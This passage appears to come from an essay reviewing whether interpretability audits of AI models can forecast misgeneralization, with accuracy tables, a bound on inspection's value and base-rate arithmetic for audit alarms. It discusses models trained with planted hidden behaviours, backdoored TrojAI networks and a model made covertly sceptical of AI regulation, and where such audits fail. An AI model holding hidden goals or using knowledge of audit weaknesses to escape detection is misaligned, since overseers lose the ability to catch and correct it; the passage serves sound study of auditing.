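| The model's answer to "because..." | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
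| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each piece of information contributed to the decision. The logit lens translates activations into words, and circuit tracing follows the influence of features from layer to layer. Only relevance patching and a simpler gradient-based method consistently increased the share of correct predictions, by about three to six percentage points.

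The logit lens probably did worse than the two successful methods because it mostly registered which piece of information the model was reading, whether or not the rule used it, just as a probe can locate cheese that the mouse ignores. The two successful methods measured the information's effect on the decision. Still, a simple program that used only the ten decisions and assumed the rule was a decision tree scored 77.1% on the models that gave no explanation. Knowing the form of the rule improved predictions nearly half as much as the best method for examining the internals.

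Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much inspection can help. Let D be the decisions an auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, X a new case, Y the model's decision on it and W the output of an inspection tool. If the auditor makes the best possible use of everything, adding W raises the chance of a correct prediction by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here, I is the information W gives about Y beyond what the auditor already has. If the behaviour and explanation already determine the answer, the limit is zero. For the n=1 mouse, behaviour in training mazes doesn't determine the goal, so inspection could help a lot, though the formula doesn't guarantee that any tool will.

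They argue that methods that do poorly in this favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits, which are harder. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training had damaged the Pando models, which scored only 85.7% as well as the original on a test of general conversation. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool can therefore fail on a test model partly because training has damaged that model.

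The Pando agents predicted new cases of a familiar kind. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied altered inputs, which is closer to moving the cheese. They took tasks that a language model usually did well, changed the prompts in ways that should not have mattered, and tried to predict which answers would be wrong. They did not plant these errors. One task was to say whether an item's price lay between two others, and one change was to the currency.

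Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. On ordinary prompts, find the part of the activations that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on an altered prompt and copy that part of its activations.
3. Insert the copy into runs on k ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the output is what the inserted result calls for. The higher the share, the more likely the model's answer to the altered prompt is to be correct.

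The table gives the AUROC for two tasks. In the second task, the model must identify which of two people in a sentence received something, and the altered version uses names from another language.

| Method | Prices, ordinary | Prices, new currency | Names, ordinary | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe on the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
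| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on ordinary price questions, but it was little better than guessing with a new currency. Counterfactual simulation kept most of its accuracy and was the best method in 8 of the 10 altered settings. This is the strongest published evidence that understanding how a network works on familiar inputs can help predict its mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

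However, the method would not have solved the mouse's problem. It has to run the model on the altered prompt, so an auditor limited to training mazes could not use it. It also requires a known mechanism, and an auditor of the n=1 mouse might start from the wrong mechanism. It predicts only whether an answer will be wrong, not what the model will do instead. The researchers were also not fully blind, since they chose alterations they knew lowered the model's accuracy.

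Some researchers try to make predictions even earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions work in which activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted a model's alignment scores afterwards. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method for forecasting the unintended effects of fine-tuning data before anyone trains on it. In one task, the method forecast that a model would show a hidden behaviour 23.2% of the time, and after training the rate was 63.4%. The forecast was a useful warning because simple searches of the data had predicted no effect.

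The 23.2% probability was still poor. Assigning it to every test case would have given a Brier score of about 0.39, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. An auditor of the mouse could similarly be right that it would do some corner-seeking but badly misjudge how much.

### How often an alarm would be right

A forecast that is accurate in a test can still be wrong most of the time in practice, because the share of bad models may be much lower. The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an audit raises an alarm for 90% of models with a dangerous goal and for 10% of models without one, and 5% of all models have such a goal. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are bad and the audit catches 45 of them. It also raises false alarms for 95 of the 950 good ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

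P(bad | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

So about two alarms in three are false. The audit is still informative, since an alarm raises the probability of a dangerous goal from 5% to 32%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.6%. The same audit gives very different results when the share of bad models changes:

| Share of models that are bad | Alarms per 1,000 models | Share of alarms that are right |
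|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 8% |
| 5% | 140 | 32% |
| 50% | 500 | 90% |
| 95% | 860 | 99% |

The n=1 mice belong near the bottom of the table, because agents trained this way have consistently misgeneralized. An alarm about one of them would almost certainly be right even if it were raised without looking at the network. A good record on these agents would therefore be little evidence of how well the method would work where bad models are rare.

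Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few bad models. If the audit in the example caught every bad model, still only 34% of the models it flagged would be bad. If it still caught 90% of bad models but flagged only 1% of good ones, 83% of the flagged models would be bad. A second audit of the 140 flagged models would have a similar effect if its mistakes were independent of the first audit's, but two methods that use the same activations probably share some mistakes.

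Published audits measure detection much more than false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and an agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. Its success rate corresponds to the 90% in the example, but nothing in the main results corresponds to the 10%. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models' answers often described faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on these false leads. These agents succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 35.5% for agents that could only chat. TrojAI's tests were better for measuring false alarms because they included clean networks.

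Huang and colleagues also tested their method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This makes methods easy to compare, but in one of their altered settings only 4% of the model's answers were wrong. If a method flagged 90% of the mistakes and 10% of the correct answers in that setting, only 27% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

### Practice for forecasting or explanation after the fact

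People who value demonstrations like the maze work see them as practice for audits that nobody can yet do well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* expresses the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", which would show whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. It adds that the analysis would have to hold for unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should use internals to anticipate failures that existing evaluations miss, and then design tests for them. On this view, the mouse is valuable because a wrong forecast about it does no harm and anyone can check the forecast within minutes.

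Experiments on language models offer some support for this view. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model to be sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. An agent that could only chat with the model identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. But two tools that worked only through the model's text raised the figure to 15. Across all the AuditBench models, the best tool of that kind reached 58.0%, ahead of every tool that used activations.

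Sceptics think these demonstrations explain failures without showing that anyone could have foreseen them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that findings about internals often don't carry over to new cases and that researchers draw stronger causal conclusions than their evidence allows. They argue that an intervention supports a claim about its average effect on the prompts researchers tested. By that standard, the experiments on the mouse's cheese channels support claims only about mazes like those Mini and colleagues used.

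The sceptics have the stronger case so far on whether audits can predict misgeneralization. The blind audits identified objectives that were already in place, and the best predictions on altered inputs required the altered inputs themselves. But an audit doesn't have to be right most of the time to be useful if its warnings are easy to check. An alarm that is right 32% of the time is a good reason to move the cheese and watch the mouse, or to ask a language model about AI policy. It is a much weaker reason to abandon a model that took months to train. When nobody can create the situation that the alarm is about, the decision has to rest on the forecast itself.
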